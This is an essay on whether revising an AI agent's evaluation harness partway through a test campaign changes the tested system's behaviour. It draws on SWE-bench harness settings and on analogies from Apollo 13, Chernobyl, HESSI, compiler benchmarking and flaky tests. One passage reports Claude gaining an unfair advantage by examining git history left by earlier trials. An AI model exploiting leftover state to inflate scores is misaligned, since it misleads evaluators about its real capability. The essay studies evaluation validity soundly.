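# Whether changing an evaluation harness during a test campaign changes how the tested system behaves

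## What an evaluation harness is and how a change to it can matter

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a task and scores the output. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and needs other software to feed it text and collect the text it produces. In an evaluation, that software and its settings are called the evaluation harness. The harness includes the prompts, the tools the model may use, the limits on time and length, the computer environment where the model works, the logging and the scoring code.

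Much current testing concerns agents, which are models that work through many steps, running commands and responding to the results. The scaffold is the part of the harness (prompts, tools, context management and stopping rules) that turns a model into an agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction between the scaffold and the evaluation harness, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and model together.

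Evaluators often revise their harnesses when they find a problem, such as a scoring bug, a broken tool, or a limit that is too tight. Sometimes they do this partway through a test campaign, a planned series of tests whose results they intend to interpret together. It is then unclear whether the later results measure the same thing as the earlier ones, and whether the revision changed how the tested system behaves.

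### One bug, step by step

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent tasks such as fixing a reported bug in a Python project. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench* documents a ready-made harness for the benchmark, which runs on Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The harness first builds the prompt. The Inspect Evals default is one line asking the model to solve the coding issue, followed by the text of the issue. Other harnesses add far more. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only the output format with one of about 2,000 words that includes worked examples and a planning procedure.

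Next the model produces text. The weights give a probability to each possible continuation, and the software samples one. The harness sets the sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely continuations come up. If the text contains a tool call, such as a command to run the project's tests, the harness has to recognise it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a strict parser rejects a call with a stray comma as malformed, while a permissive one repairs it and carries on.

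The command then runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Inspect Evals gives the sandbox no internet access by default and stops any command after 210 seconds. The time limit varies between harnesses. EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic* describes a harness for the same kind of task with a 60-second limit. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* lists defaults of 60 seconds for Claude and 120 for OpenAI's Codex, and shows how to raise the limit to ten minutes for slow builds and test suites. Harnesses also differ in whether the shell keeps its state between commands. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* describes a small scaffold that runs every command independently, so a shell variable set in one command is gone by the next.

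The result comes back as text. Before calling the model again, the harness assembles the context, which is the text the model's next output will depend on. The mini-swe-agent scaffold simply appends each step to the history. A sample configuration in *SWE-Agent Cli Guides* keeps only the last five observations, so earlier ones are no longer available to the model.

This loop repeats until the agent submits its fix or reaches a limit. By default, Inspect Evals allows 30 messages and EvalScope allows 250 steps. A run that hits a limit is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect", according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Finally, the scoring code runs tests on the repaired project. The fix passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still do.

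### From ten minutes to thirty seconds

Suppose the project's full test suite takes four minutes and the harness allows ten minutes per command. The agent edits a function, runs the suite and sees that the bug is gone but two tests elsewhere now fail. It corrects the edit, runs the suite again and submits.

With a thirty-second limit, nothing has to change until the agent first runs the test suite. Then the harness kills the process, and the agent gets a timeout notice instead of a list of failures. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) explains that after a timeout, mini-swe-agent's scaffold adds the error to the context and continues the run. According to *My Python Script Timed Out*, a help page for Gumloop, a commercial agent platform, the agent may get some partial output and typically tries a different approach.

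The agent might run only the test file closest to the bug, which would not reveal the two failures elsewhere. It might start the suite in the background and check the output later, if the sandbox allows that. Or it might submit without testing. Only the background run is likely to lead to the same fix as before.

The shorter limit also interacts with the other settings. If a system message and the task take up two of the 30 messages, 28 remain, enough for fourteen exchanges of one command and one result. Every timeout uses one of the fourteen. If the scaffold keeps only the last five observations, it drops the source file the agent was working from after five more results, including timeouts, and reopening the file uses another exchange.

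A short time limit on commands can also help. UK AISI recommends limiting individual commands so that one doesn't use up the time for the whole task, and its example allows fifteen minutes per task and three per command. If the command limit were ten minutes, a single hanging command would use two thirds of the task's time. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether changing the limit will raise or lower the score, or by how much.

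How the harness reports the timeout also matters. ConnectOnion (2026), the developer of an agent framework, described a case in which an agent asked for two hours to run a command. The framework silently reduced the limit to ten minutes, then stopped the command and returned an ordinary result. The log recorded a success, and the agent proceeded as if the command had finished. An agent fixing a bug could similarly submit a faulty repair after treating an unfinished test run as complete.

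### The run as a draw from a distribution

The same agent on the same task will often take different steps on two occasions, because its outputs are samples. One altered run therefore proves little, and the comparison has to be between distributions of runs. Let θ stand for the weights, h for the part of the harness that acts during the run, e for the state of the environment at the start, and g for the scoring rule. A trajectory τ is the full course of a run: each model output, each result and the state of the environment along the way. Then

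τ ~ P(τ | θ, h, e)  and  score = g(τ).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, supply most of what is inside P. At step t the model's action a<sub>t</sub> is a draw from a policy π<sub>θ</sub>, given the context c<sub>h</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) that the harness constructs from everything accumulated so far, s<sub>t</sub>. With a second term, q<sub>h</sub>, for the result o<sub>t</sub> that comes back and the new state of the environment, the whole run is a product over steps:

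P(τ | θ, h, e) = ∏<sub>t</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>h</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)) · q<sub>h</sub>(o<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>t+1</sub> | a<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>t</sub>).

The time limit on each command is part of q<sub>h</sub>. If a test suite takes four minutes, the agent receives a report under a ten-minute limit and a timeout notice under a thirty-second limit. The function π<sub>θ</sub> is the same in both cases, but its input at the next step differs, which changes the probabilities of the next action. If no command takes longer than thirty seconds, the two distributions are the same and the change has no effect. Otherwise, they differ from the first slow command onward, or from the first action if the prompt tells the agent what the limit is.

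A harness change can have three effects, each of which calls for different evidence. In the first, the score changes but the behaviour does not, because the evaluators replace the grader g and leave P unchanged. Anthropic describes a grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Correcting such a grader changes the marks of some old runs but none of their steps, so evaluators can measure the whole effect by rescoring the stored logs.

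The second effect is that behaviour changes during the run, because the change to h also changes P. The old logs are of little use here because they contain no runs under the new limit, so someone has to run the agent again.

The third is carry-over, meaning that something persists into later runs. Each run starts from some state e, and unless the harness resets everything, e depends on what happened in the previous run. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the project's record of past edits) left by earlier trials.

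Real revisions tend to mix these. The CORE-Bench repair came with a less constrained scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. We cannot tell from the two totals alone how much of that rise came from fairer marking and how much from the agent working differently. The scoring rule is also not always separate from the run. If the agent can execute the scoring code, or gets its score back and tries again, then g is also part of h, and a change in marking can change behaviour.

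### What counts as the system under test

Changing the harness does not change frozen weights. Whether it changes the tested system depends on how the evaluators define the system under test, which is whatever they want the result to describe. If that is the weights alone, a shorter limit leaves the system unchanged, because π<sub>θ</sub> is the same function and only its inputs differ. If it is the weights together with the scaffold and environment, the evaluators have replaced part of the system in the middle of testing it. Two people who define the system differently can therefore look at the same logs, disagree about whether the system changed, and both be right.

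Writers currently use the term in both ways. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between asking which model contributes more under a fixed harness and asking which agent product performs best end to end. Zhang and colleagues find that people read a single score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the agent, and they hold that only the last reading is well defined. That seems a little strong, since they also accept that one locked harness gives a clean ranking of models under that harness. But that ranking no longer holds if the harness changes halfway through a campaign.

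The effect of a harness setting can outlast the setting only if something stores it, because frozen weights retain nothing from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues note that even between two steps of a single run, the model has no memory beyond what the harness puts into its context. The effect can persist in a memory store that the harness reloads, in sandbox files that nobody wiped, or in a shared service such as a database or a package cache. It can also persist through further training on the test runs, which changes the weights θ. For example, an agent working under the thirty-second limit might write in its notes that the full test suite always times out. The evaluators then restore the ten-minute limit, but the next run loads the notes and the agent does not try the suite. Deleting the notes would fix this, but the behavior might remain if the developer had trained the model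 on those runs.

### What changing it mid-campaign adds

Suppose a campaign has 500 tasks and the limit changes after the 250th. The two halves then differ in much more than the limit. They contain different tasks, and if the evaluators started with the easy ones, scores will fall even if the new limit has no effect. The model may also differ, if its developer updates the hosted version during the campaign.

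The date of a test can by itself affect the score. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, found that companies hosting open models served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. It observed that new releases often come with bugs that the companies fix over time, so the same weights might score higher a month later. Tests that use the live web have a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues cite a re-examination of BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, which found that a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

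A harness may change without the evaluators choosing to change it. On 1 April 2026, Inspect Evals raised its command time limit from 180 to 210 seconds because a new version of the underlying Inspect framework enforced a higher minimum. A team that updated its software during a campaign could have received the new limit this way. Inspect Evals pins its task dataset to a fixed revision, but its default environment images are tagged "latest", which can point to a new build at any time.

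In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a guide written for research on teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) examined the design in which a researcher measures one group, does something to it and measures it again. They used it as a "bad example" because so many other things can explain the difference. One is history, meaning other events that happen between the two measurements. In a 1940 study, France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda, and the news seemed a likelier cause of their changed attitudes than the reading. Similarly, if a hosting company fixes a bug between two halves of a test campaign, the fix could explain a difference in the results.

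Two of Campbell and Stanley's other threats to validity come from the measurement itself. "Testing" is the effect of taking one test on the scores of a second. People new to intelligence tests gained as much as three to five IQ points on average the second time, though no one had told them what they got wrong. "Instrumentation" is a change in the measuring instrument, the observers or the scorers. Someone grading essays may become harsher or more lenient between the first batch and the second, so Campbell and Stanley suggest mixing the two batches together and grading the essays without knowing which batch each came from.

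A revised scoring rule is instrumentation in the strict sense. Carry-over from run to run resembles testing, except that evaluators can remove it by wiping the sandbox, whereas they can't erase a pupil's memory of an earlier test. The thirty-second limit fits neither threat as well. A stretched spring scale gives the wrong weight without changing the object, but a harness supplies much of what the agent responds to as well as taking the measurement. The limit is closer to the reactive measures Campbell and Stanley discuss, such as a weigh-in that prompts people to lose weight or a microphone that alters how a group talks. To isolate the new limit's effect, evaluators need a bridge run, in which the same systems attempt the same tasks under both limits at about the same time, with nothing carried over between the two sets of runs.

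## Accident investigations in which the test changed the system

During test campaigns on spacecraft and power stations, the procedure or the equipment sometimes changed partway through. When serious damage followed, official boards investigated. They could rarely arrange anything like a bridge run, because the system in its original condition no longer existed, but they could often trace an effect step by step using instrument records, damaged parts and tests on similar hardware.

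### The Apollo 13 oxygen tank

In April 1970, nearly 56 hours into the Apollo 13 mission, an oxygen tank failed in the service module, which held the spacecraft's power supply. The neighbouring tank then leaked too, and without oxygen the fuel cells stopped producing electricity. The crew gave up the Moon landing and returned to Earth. Edgar Cortright, who chaired the review board, submitted NASA's *Report of the Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970) on 15 June, before some special tests were finished.

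The Apollo 13 Review Board concluded in its *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* that a fire had broken out inside oxygen tank 2, most probably when fan motor wires short-circuited. It found that an improvised procedure for emptying the tank on the ground, about two weeks before launch, had damaged those wires.

The tank held oxygen under high pressure. Electric heaters kept the pressure up as the crew drew oxygen, and fans stirred the contents. The fan wires ran close to the heaters and had Teflon insulation, which burns in such dense oxygen once ignited. Two thermostatic switches protected the heaters from overheating by cutting the current at about 80°F (27°C).

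North American Rockwell, the main contractor, wrote the original specification in 1962 around the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. In 1965 it revised the specification so that ground crews would run the heaters at 65 volts to pressurise the tank faster. Beech Aircraft, which made the tank, did not update its specification for the switches, so they were still rated for 30 volts. The Apollo 13 Review Board found that this did no harm while the switches stayed closed, but an electric arc would weld a switch shut if it started to open at 65 volts.

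Before March 1970, no switch had needed to open while the heater current was flowing. Ground crews used the heaters only when the tank was fairly full, and the cold oxygen kept the switches closed. In flight, a switch would open only if the tank was almost empty. Beech had tested in an oven that the switches opened and closed, but not under load. Nobody tested them at 65 volts, either during acceptance or in the qualification tests meant to show that the design met its requirements with margin.

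Tank 2 then went through the countdown demonstration test, a rehearsal for launch. It released only 8% of its contents when it should have released 50%, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions. The engineers postponed the problem and continued the rehearsal. After a second attempt failed, they consulted both contractors and concluded that a loose fill tube was probably letting gas escape without emptying the tank. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, suggests that the tube may have come loose when the shelf holding the tank dropped about five centimetres at the contractor's plant. North American retested the shelf after modifying it, but without any cryogenic (extremely cold) liquid, so the retest probably couldn't have exposed a problem with emptying.

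The engineers decided to boil the oxygen off with the tank's own heaters. On 27 and 28 March they ran the heaters at 65 volts for about eight hours, and on 30 March they ran them again for a shorter time. The Apollo 13 Review Board noted that nobody had used this procedure before or qualified the tank for it. Yet the voltage and current stayed within the heaters' written limits, so anyone checking the procedure against those limits would have approved it.

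As the tank emptied, the switches warmed up and started to open under 65 volts, and the arc probably welded them shut. The heaters stayed on. In later tests, the investigators found that parts of the heater assembly could have reached about 1000°F (540°C), hot enough to crack or destroy the Teflon. From then on, the tank was dangerous whenever it contained oxygen and had power.

Several people could have noticed that the switches had not opened. The NASA Office of Logic Design points out that the temperature gauge read only up to 80°F, so nobody could read the actual temperature from it. But the reading went off the top of the scale early in the procedure, and the Apollo 13 Review Board says this should have alerted the engineers that the switches were due to open. An ammeter on the control panel would have shown that they hadn't. Officials from NASA and both contractors reviewed the procedure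 before the flight, but many of them did not know how long the heaters had been on.

Later checks had little chance of finding the damage. Nobody could inspect the wiring once the tank was assembled, and a 500-volt electrical test from outside would pass as long as the bare wires were far enough apart. The board made that point about scrapes during assembly, but it applies to heat damage too. In flight the heaters worked normally until the accident.

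This is a very clear case of carry-over. The altered step emptied the tank as intended, but the damage stayed in the tank until the fans and wiring were used in space. The evidence is strong but indirect, because nobody recovered the tank. The board wrote that the improvised procedure "almost certainly set the stage" for the accident. The fire required both the underrated switches already in the tank and the new procedure, since other tanks of the series had run for thousands of hours in space without failing.

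### The Chernobyl turbine test

At Chernobyl, in April 1986, the harmful change was in the condition of the reactor, which depended on how the operators had run it over the previous day. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, wrote two accounts. The first, INSAG-1 (1986), relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. The revision, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, includes a report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which supplies most of the times below.

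The test had a safety purpose. The designers proposed that, if the plant lost its electricity supply, a turbogenerator (a steam turbine with its generator) would power the reactor's cooling pumps as it ran down. Unit 4 had gone into service in 1983 without a test of this arrangement. Staff had tried it on Unit 3 in 1982, found that the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough, and tested modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. The plan in 1986 was to reduce the reactor to 700 megawatts (MW) of heat, a little over a fifth of full power, shut off the steam to turbogenerator 8, and let it drive four of the eight main circulating pumps as it slowed.

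In the IAEA chronology, the operators began to lower the reactor's power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached half power, 1,600 MW, before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required, and the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test. The reactor stayed at about half power until 23:10, with the emergency cooling still disconnected.

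When the operators resumed, the power fell to 720 MW by 00:05, close to the planned level, and then kept falling. At 00:28, at about 500 MW, they switched from one automatic control system to another and the power dropped to 30 MW. INSAG-1 attributed the drop to operator error. The IAEA group later wrote that there had apparently been no operator error as such, and the Soviet commission could not determine why it happened.

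Such a drop in power changes a reactor's condition for hours. The reactor produces xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction. At high power, neutrons destroy much of the xenon, but after a reduction it builds up. To raise the power again, the operators had to pull out control rods, which also absorb neutrons. By about 01:00 they had stabilised the reactor at 200 MW but could not get it to 700 MW. They went ahead with the test at 200 MW.

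The operating reactivity margin is the number of rods still effectively in the core. Plant rules required a shutdown if it fell to 15. Analysts later calculated a margin of eight from data recorded at 01:22:30. The operators probably did not know it was that low. The IAEA group explained that the equipment for calculating the margin was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. The operators also thought they needed the margin to spread power evenly through the core, and nobody had told them that it affected whether an emergency shutdown would work.

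Withdrawing most of the control rods changed how the reactor behaved in two ways. First, water absorbs neutrons, so in this type of reactor more steam in the cooling channels can speed up the reaction, and the effect is larger when most of the rods are out. Second, the rods had a design fault. Below the absorbing part of each rod hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod started to descend, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. With nearly all the rods at the top, an emergency shutdown would do this across much of the core at once, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

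The Chernobyl test began at 01:23:04. Over the next 35 seconds the flow of cooling water fell by 10 to 15%, but according to the Soviet commission the power did not rise and no reading required the operators to act. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later the instruments showed the power above 530 MW and rising fast, and within nine seconds a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The IAEA group considered the insertion of the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but said nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

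At about 00:43 the operators blocked a safety trip that would have shut the reactor down automatically when both turbogenerators stopped. Turbogenerator 7 was already off, and they had decided to disconnect number 8 for a vibration measurement that belonged to a different test programme. Plant rules required the block at such low power. Had the trip been active, it would have driven the same rods into the same core when the turbine stopped, and might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier. INSAG-1 stated that the trip "would have saved the reactor", but the IAEA group withdrew this in 1992.

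The 1992 report also corrected other parts of the earlier account. The Soviet delegation had blamed an improbable combination of rule violations by the staff, and INSAG-1 had largely accepted this. But no rule prohibited running below 700 MW. Disconnecting the emergency cooling was an approved step in the test and did not affect the accident, although leaving it off for 11 hours suggested a careless attitude to safety. Most importantly, engineers had discovered the fault in the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants that he would restrict how many rods could be fully withdrawn, but he never did. In Vienna, the Soviet experts had not mentioned the fault.

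The IAEA group still faulted the operators for running the reactor with too small a margin, and criticised them most harshly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. The Soviet commission disagreed, and held that nobody could blame the operators for working at 200 MW when no rule forbade it. Both can be right about the rules, because the general operating rules permitted that power level but the test programme specified a different one. Nobody had analysed what this particular test would do at 200 MW after a long delay and a near-shutdown.

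The commission thought that the accident might not have happened if the test had been run at 700 MW, but said that studies would have to confirm this. It also described how a reactor of this type could get into a similar state without a test. After an automatic power reduction from full power, the margin could fall below 15 rods within about an hour, and any shutdown after that might have had the same result. The changed test therefore brought the reactor into a condition where an existing weakness mattered.

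Part of the mechanism is still disputed. The operators had started two extra pumps at 01:03 and 01:07, as planned, so all eight were running at a power where the core produced little steam. The IAEA group believed that the water was then so close to boiling that it boiled at or near the bottom of the core, which made the reactor less stable. The Soviet commission thought that the extra pumps had, if anything, hindered the surge. A critic writing in Nuclear Engineering International rejected the boiling explanation and had told the IAEA so in 1987. Investigators cannot settle the question from the records, because the plant's main recording program stopped three times in the last hour and did not log the reactor's power. They had to fill the gaps with models, and in one model, varying the starting distribution of power by 20% changed the rate of the surge from 400 to 1,000 MW per second.

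### The HESSI vibration test

On 21 March 2000, the test team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) believed it was following its plan exactly, whereas the engineers at Kennedy and the operators at Chernobyl knew they were departing from theirs. The JPL team had mounted HESSI, a spacecraft for studying solar flares that was later renamed RHESSI, on a shaker to find out whether it could withstand the stresses of launch.

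Worth and Phillips present the investigation board's findings in *Results of the HESSI Test Mishap Investigation*. After ten other runs that day, the team moved on to a strength test of the structure, a short burst of vibration at 7.5 g. As a precaution, the team planned to start with six bursts at a quarter of that level, about 1.9 g, and then one at half level, and to review the data before the full burst. The first quarter-level burst reached 21 g.

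The spacecraft stood on a slip table, a metal plate that slid on a film of oil over a granite block. A bearing in the shaker's support had broken, and the shaker had shifted, tilting the table until it touched the granite and stuck when at rest. Before a burst, the controlling computer sends a weak noise signal, called a self-check, to measure how readily the table moves, and uses the response to calculate how hard to push. Worth and Phillips explain that this self-check was too weak to free the table. The computer therefore calculated that it needed a very large force, and when that force broke the table loose, the motion overshot. In NASA's *Board Finds Cause of HESSI Mishap* (2000), Denny Kross, the board's chairman, compared this to pushing on a sticky window until it comes free and slams down.

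Starting at a quarter of the full level was a sensible precaution, but it relied on a lower setting producing a proportionally weaker shake, which was no longer the case. The burst damaged the structure and three of the four solar arrays. Within days, JPL's *Hessi Sustains Damage During Vibration Testing* (2000) reported that the launch, planned for July, would be no earlier than the following January.

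The table had been sticking all day. Worth and Phillips found signs of it in the recordings from the run just before the accident, and the operators remembered unusual readings at low frequencies. Metal from the table had rubbed off on the granite, which would have taken minutes of contact. The spacecraft probably survived the earlier runs despite the sticking because the computer corrected the force continuously using sensors on the table, whereas for the burst it relied on what it had calculated beforehand. The investigators do not state this explanation explicitly.

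The board came closer than the other investigators to repeating the event. It put 700 pounds of lead shot on the table to stand in for the spacecraft and ran the burst again. The first attempt produced electrical spikes that were not in the original data, so the investigators replaced a faulty component. The next attempt, again at the quarter-level setting, overshot even the tolerance for a full-level test. It was still weaker than the burst that damaged HESSI, and Worth and Phillips attribute the difference partly to the table being cold this time. They report no matching run with the table properly aligned. The case for the sticking table therefore rests on the partial repeat, the broken bearing, the recordings and the elimination of other causes, including a weakness in the spacecraft itself.

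JPL had no scheduled inspections of the shaker. Nobody on the test team knew they could look at the computer's calculated response and drive voltage before starting the burst, which would have warned them. They also hadn't tried the burst on the table without the spacecraft, although Worth and Phillips call this common practice. The engineer who set up the shaker said it was aligned and working at the time, but a check made at setup covers only the equipment as it was then. An AI harness that takes in a new time limit through a later software update has the same problem.

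### What accident reports cannot count

Investigators start with the damage and work back to its cause. NASA classifies mishaps by financial loss, injury and visibility, and it put HESSI in the most serious class because the damage exceeded a million dollars. NASA's rules also cover close calls, so some altered tests that nearly caused harm get a report. But if engineers change a procedure and nothing goes wrong, there is usually no investigation.

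Accident reports cover only tests that did harm, so they can't show how often changed tests do harm. Even a complete set of reports would give only the share of harmful tests in which something had changed during the campaign. Someone deciding whether to alter a test needs to compare the chance of harm after a change with the chance of harm without one.

Accident reports alone cannot show whether changing a test raises the risk of harm. Suppose 20 of 10,000 tests end in serious damage, and investigators find a mid-campaign change in 15 of the 20. If engineers changed 2,000 of the tests, serious damage followed 0.75% of the changed tests and about 0.06% of the others, so the risk was roughly twelve times higher in the changed tests. If they changed 7,500, the rate was 0.2% in both groups. The 20 accident reports would be the same in both cases. Apollo 13, Chernobyl and HESSI are an even worse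 sample, because they were selected for this section for involving a changed test or changed equipment.

Some changes described in the Chernobyl investigation passed without an accident. Between the tests of 1984 and 1985, the planners doubled the number of pumps that the slowing turbogenerator had to drive. They also disconnected the emergency cooling in both years. We know this only because the Soviet commission looked into the test's history after the 1986 disaster. Similar changes at other plants may have left no public record.

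Investigators can also mistake a departure from procedure for a cause, because they naturally look for such departures and most long tests probably contain a few. INSAG-1 treated the disconnected cooling and the blocked trip as serious violations, but six years later the same group concluded that neither had made the accident worse. A change made before an accident may therefore not have contributed to it, and investigators needed detailed work on the rods and the core to identify the changes that did.

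Accident reports can also lead researchers to underestimate harm when damage appears late or nobody connects it to the test. If someone had reviewed the improvised procedures at Kennedy Space Center in early April 1970, the emptying of tank 2 would have looked like a success. To estimate how often a change does harm, researchers need to count the uneventful tests too, and preferably decide in advance which tests get the change.

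## Experiments on software tests and school tests

A software researcher can run the same program thousands of times, change one detail of the setup and record every result, including the runs where the change did nothing. Education officials can give two versions of a test to similar groups of pupils in the same year. Both can vary the procedure while keeping the program the same or the pupils similar, which the investigators of Apollo 13 and Chernobyl could not do.

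### The same program at different speeds

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor. The widely used compiler gcc has several optimisation levels, and O3 tries harder than O2 to make a program fast. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) measured whether O3 helps in order to find out how easily an irrelevant detail of the setup could change the answer.

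They divided each program's running time under O2 by its running time under O3, so a result above 1 means O3 made the program faster. They used all twelve C programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard collection for measuring speed that includes a Perl interpreter (perlbench), a file compressor (bzip2) and a chess program (sjeng). They ran each program 5,940 times, which took twelve days for sjeng alone.

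The researchers varied two details that don't affect what a program computes. The first was the size of the environment variables, a block of text settings that the operating system passes to every program. A longer user name is enough to change this size. The researchers changed it by lengthening a dummy variable that none of the programs used, 63 bytes at a time. The second was the link order, the order in which the build software joins separately compiled files into one program.

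The size of the environment variables and the link order both affect where a program's data and instructions sit in memory. The operating system loads the environment variables ahead of the stack, where a program keeps its local variables, so a longer block of settings shifts the stack. Processors fetch memory in fixed-size blocks and use addresses to predict whether one operation has to wait for another, so the same local variables can be slower to use at a different address. The link order similarly moves the program's instructions. On a simulated processor, the speed of bzip2 depended on whether one frequently run loop fitted into a single block.

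On a machine with a Core 2 processor, the measured effect of O3 on perlbench ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup across 33 link orders. Changing only the size of the environment variables made the performance ratio vary from 0.91 to 1.07 for perlbench and from 0.88 to 1.09 for lbm, a fluid simulation.

| Processor | Detail varied | Programs for which O3 could appear either helpful or harmful | Median gap between highest and lowest ratio |
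|---|---|---|---|
| Core 2 | Link order | 5 of 12 | 0.02 |
| Core 2 | Environment size | 4 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Pentium 4 | Link order | 9 of 9 | 0.08 |
| Pentium 4 | Environment size | 6 of 9 | 0.04 |

For a typical program on the Core 2, the bias was only one or two percentage points, but it could reverse the conclusion because the benefit of O3 was also small. A bias of this size would hardly matter in a comparison of two programs where one takes twice as long as the other. But Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed 133 papers from four computing conferences and found a median reported speedup of 10%, a size the larger biases can reach. None of the papers had dealt with the problem adequately.

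Repeating the measurement did not reveal the bias. The researchers ran each program five times per setup and optimization level, and the repeats agreed closely, so someone working with a single setup would have had a precise but misleading number. Even averaged over all twelve programs, the speedup still varied by 7% across 66 setups. No simple rule could have corrected for the bias, because the best link order on one processor was often not the best on the other, and steadily enlarging the environment made O3 look better, then worse, then better again.

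To check their explanation, the researchers forced the stack to start at the same address whatever the size of the environment. The effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which copies the environment variables into a second area of memory when it starts. Fixing the position of that area too made the effect on perlbench much smaller. This is strong evidence that memory position changed the speed, though the evidence about why is weaker. Of 340 hardware events the researchers counted, one was ten times as frequent in the slowest setup as in the fastest, but they could not trace it to particular instructions.

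They also proposed setup randomisation, a way to measure O3 despite the bias. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 setups, and compared the average times. O3 made perlbench faster by 0.7%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The method averages out only the details that someone thought to vary. The researchers mention that room temperature can also affect the processor, and running all 484 setups at the same room temperature would not reveal that effect.

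The timings in these experiments were accurate. The program ran slower in some setups, so its behaviour changed during the run, and rescoring could not have corrected for that. A researcher who measured O2 on Monday, installed an update that lengthened a folder path in the environment, and measured O3 on Tuesday would have attributed the combined effect of the longer path and the change to O3 to O3 alone.

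### When logging hides a bug

Adding a line of logging can change whether a bug appears, because logging takes time and some bugs depend on timing. The change seems even more harmless than a new link order because logging is only meant to record what happens.

Suppose a program counts finished downloads, and two threads (parts of the program that run at the same time) can each add to the count. A thread does this by reading the count, adding one and writing the result back. If the count is 7 and both threads read it before either has written, both write 8 and one download isn't counted. Suppose also that each update takes a microsecond, and the two threads often start their updates less than a microsecond apart.

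A programmer looking for the missing download makes the second thread log a message before it reads the count. Logging takes 50 microseconds, and by then the first thread has finished, so the second thread reads 8 and correctly writes 9. The programmer sees no error in any logged run and removes the logging line, and the error comes back.

This is the probe effect, which Jason Gait described in concurrent programs in 1986. It also occurs in electronics, where an oscilloscope probe adds a little capacitance to the circuit it measures, which can make a working circuit fail or a faulty one work. In software, a delay can hide a bug or expose it, depending on where it falls, and testers sometimes use this effect deliberately. In experiments on Java programs with planted timing bugs, the bugs almost never appeared in ordinary runs, and inserting delays made them far more likely to appear.

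In the download example, the programmer can't find the problem by reading the new logs, because every logged run is correct. The programmer has to compare something available both with and without logging, such as the final count. Evaluators who add logging to a harness halfway through a campaign have to do the same. The few microseconds that logging adds will rarely matter if an agent runs one command at a time and waits for the result. They could matter if several agents write to the same files, or if the code under repair has its own timing bug.

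### Tests that depend on their order

Programmers usually keep a suite of small automated tests and rerun it after every change to the code. Each test should give the same result whichever tests ran before it, but it often doesn't when two tests share something.

Suppose a shop program stores its currency in a variable that starts out as dollars. Test A checks that the program displays a price of five as "$5". Test B sets the variable to euros, checks for the euro sign, and never sets it back. Both tests pass if A runs first, but A fails if B runs first, even though nobody has changed either test or the program.

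A test can also pass only because an earlier one ran. *Empirically revisiting the test independence assumption* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of one test that creates a file and another that reads it. Both pass in the usual order, but the test that reads the file fails if it runs first or alone.

They looked for such tests in four real programs and found some in every suite, whether people had written it or a tool had generated it. Four programs are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that the problem isn't confined to careless programmers. The researchers also tried five techniques for test prioritisation, which reorder a suite so that the most informative tests run first. With all five, a suite that had passed in its original order could fail after reordering. *iDFlakies* (Lam, Oei and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes order dependence as a prominent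 cause of flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code.

The iDFlakies tool looks for these tests by rerunning a suite in different orders. In the currency example, a random shuffle exposes the problem half the time, by putting B before A, and ten independent shuffles would all miss it only about once in a thousand attempts. A shuffle is less likely to expose the failure if it needs three tests in a particular order, which happens one time in six, or if some other test resets the variable in between. When a test fails after a shuffle, the programmer can repeat both the new order and the old one. If the test keeps failing in the new order and passing in the old one, order is the likely cause. If its result changes between runs of the same order, something else is varying.

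Zhang, Jalali and colleagues define a dependent test by its visible result, so state left by an earlier test does not count if it never changes a pass into a fail. That definition is too narrow for studying an agent's behaviour, because a file from an earlier run might lead the agent to a different repair that also passes.

Evaluators can change the effective order of tasks in a campaign without meaning to. If they stop after task 250 to fix the harness and resume in a fresh sandbox, task 251 runs as if it were the first, because whatever the earlier tasks left behind is gone. Splitting the remaining tasks between several machines would have a similar effect. In either case, the scores might shift even if the fix itself did nothing.

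### The reading scores that fell in 1986

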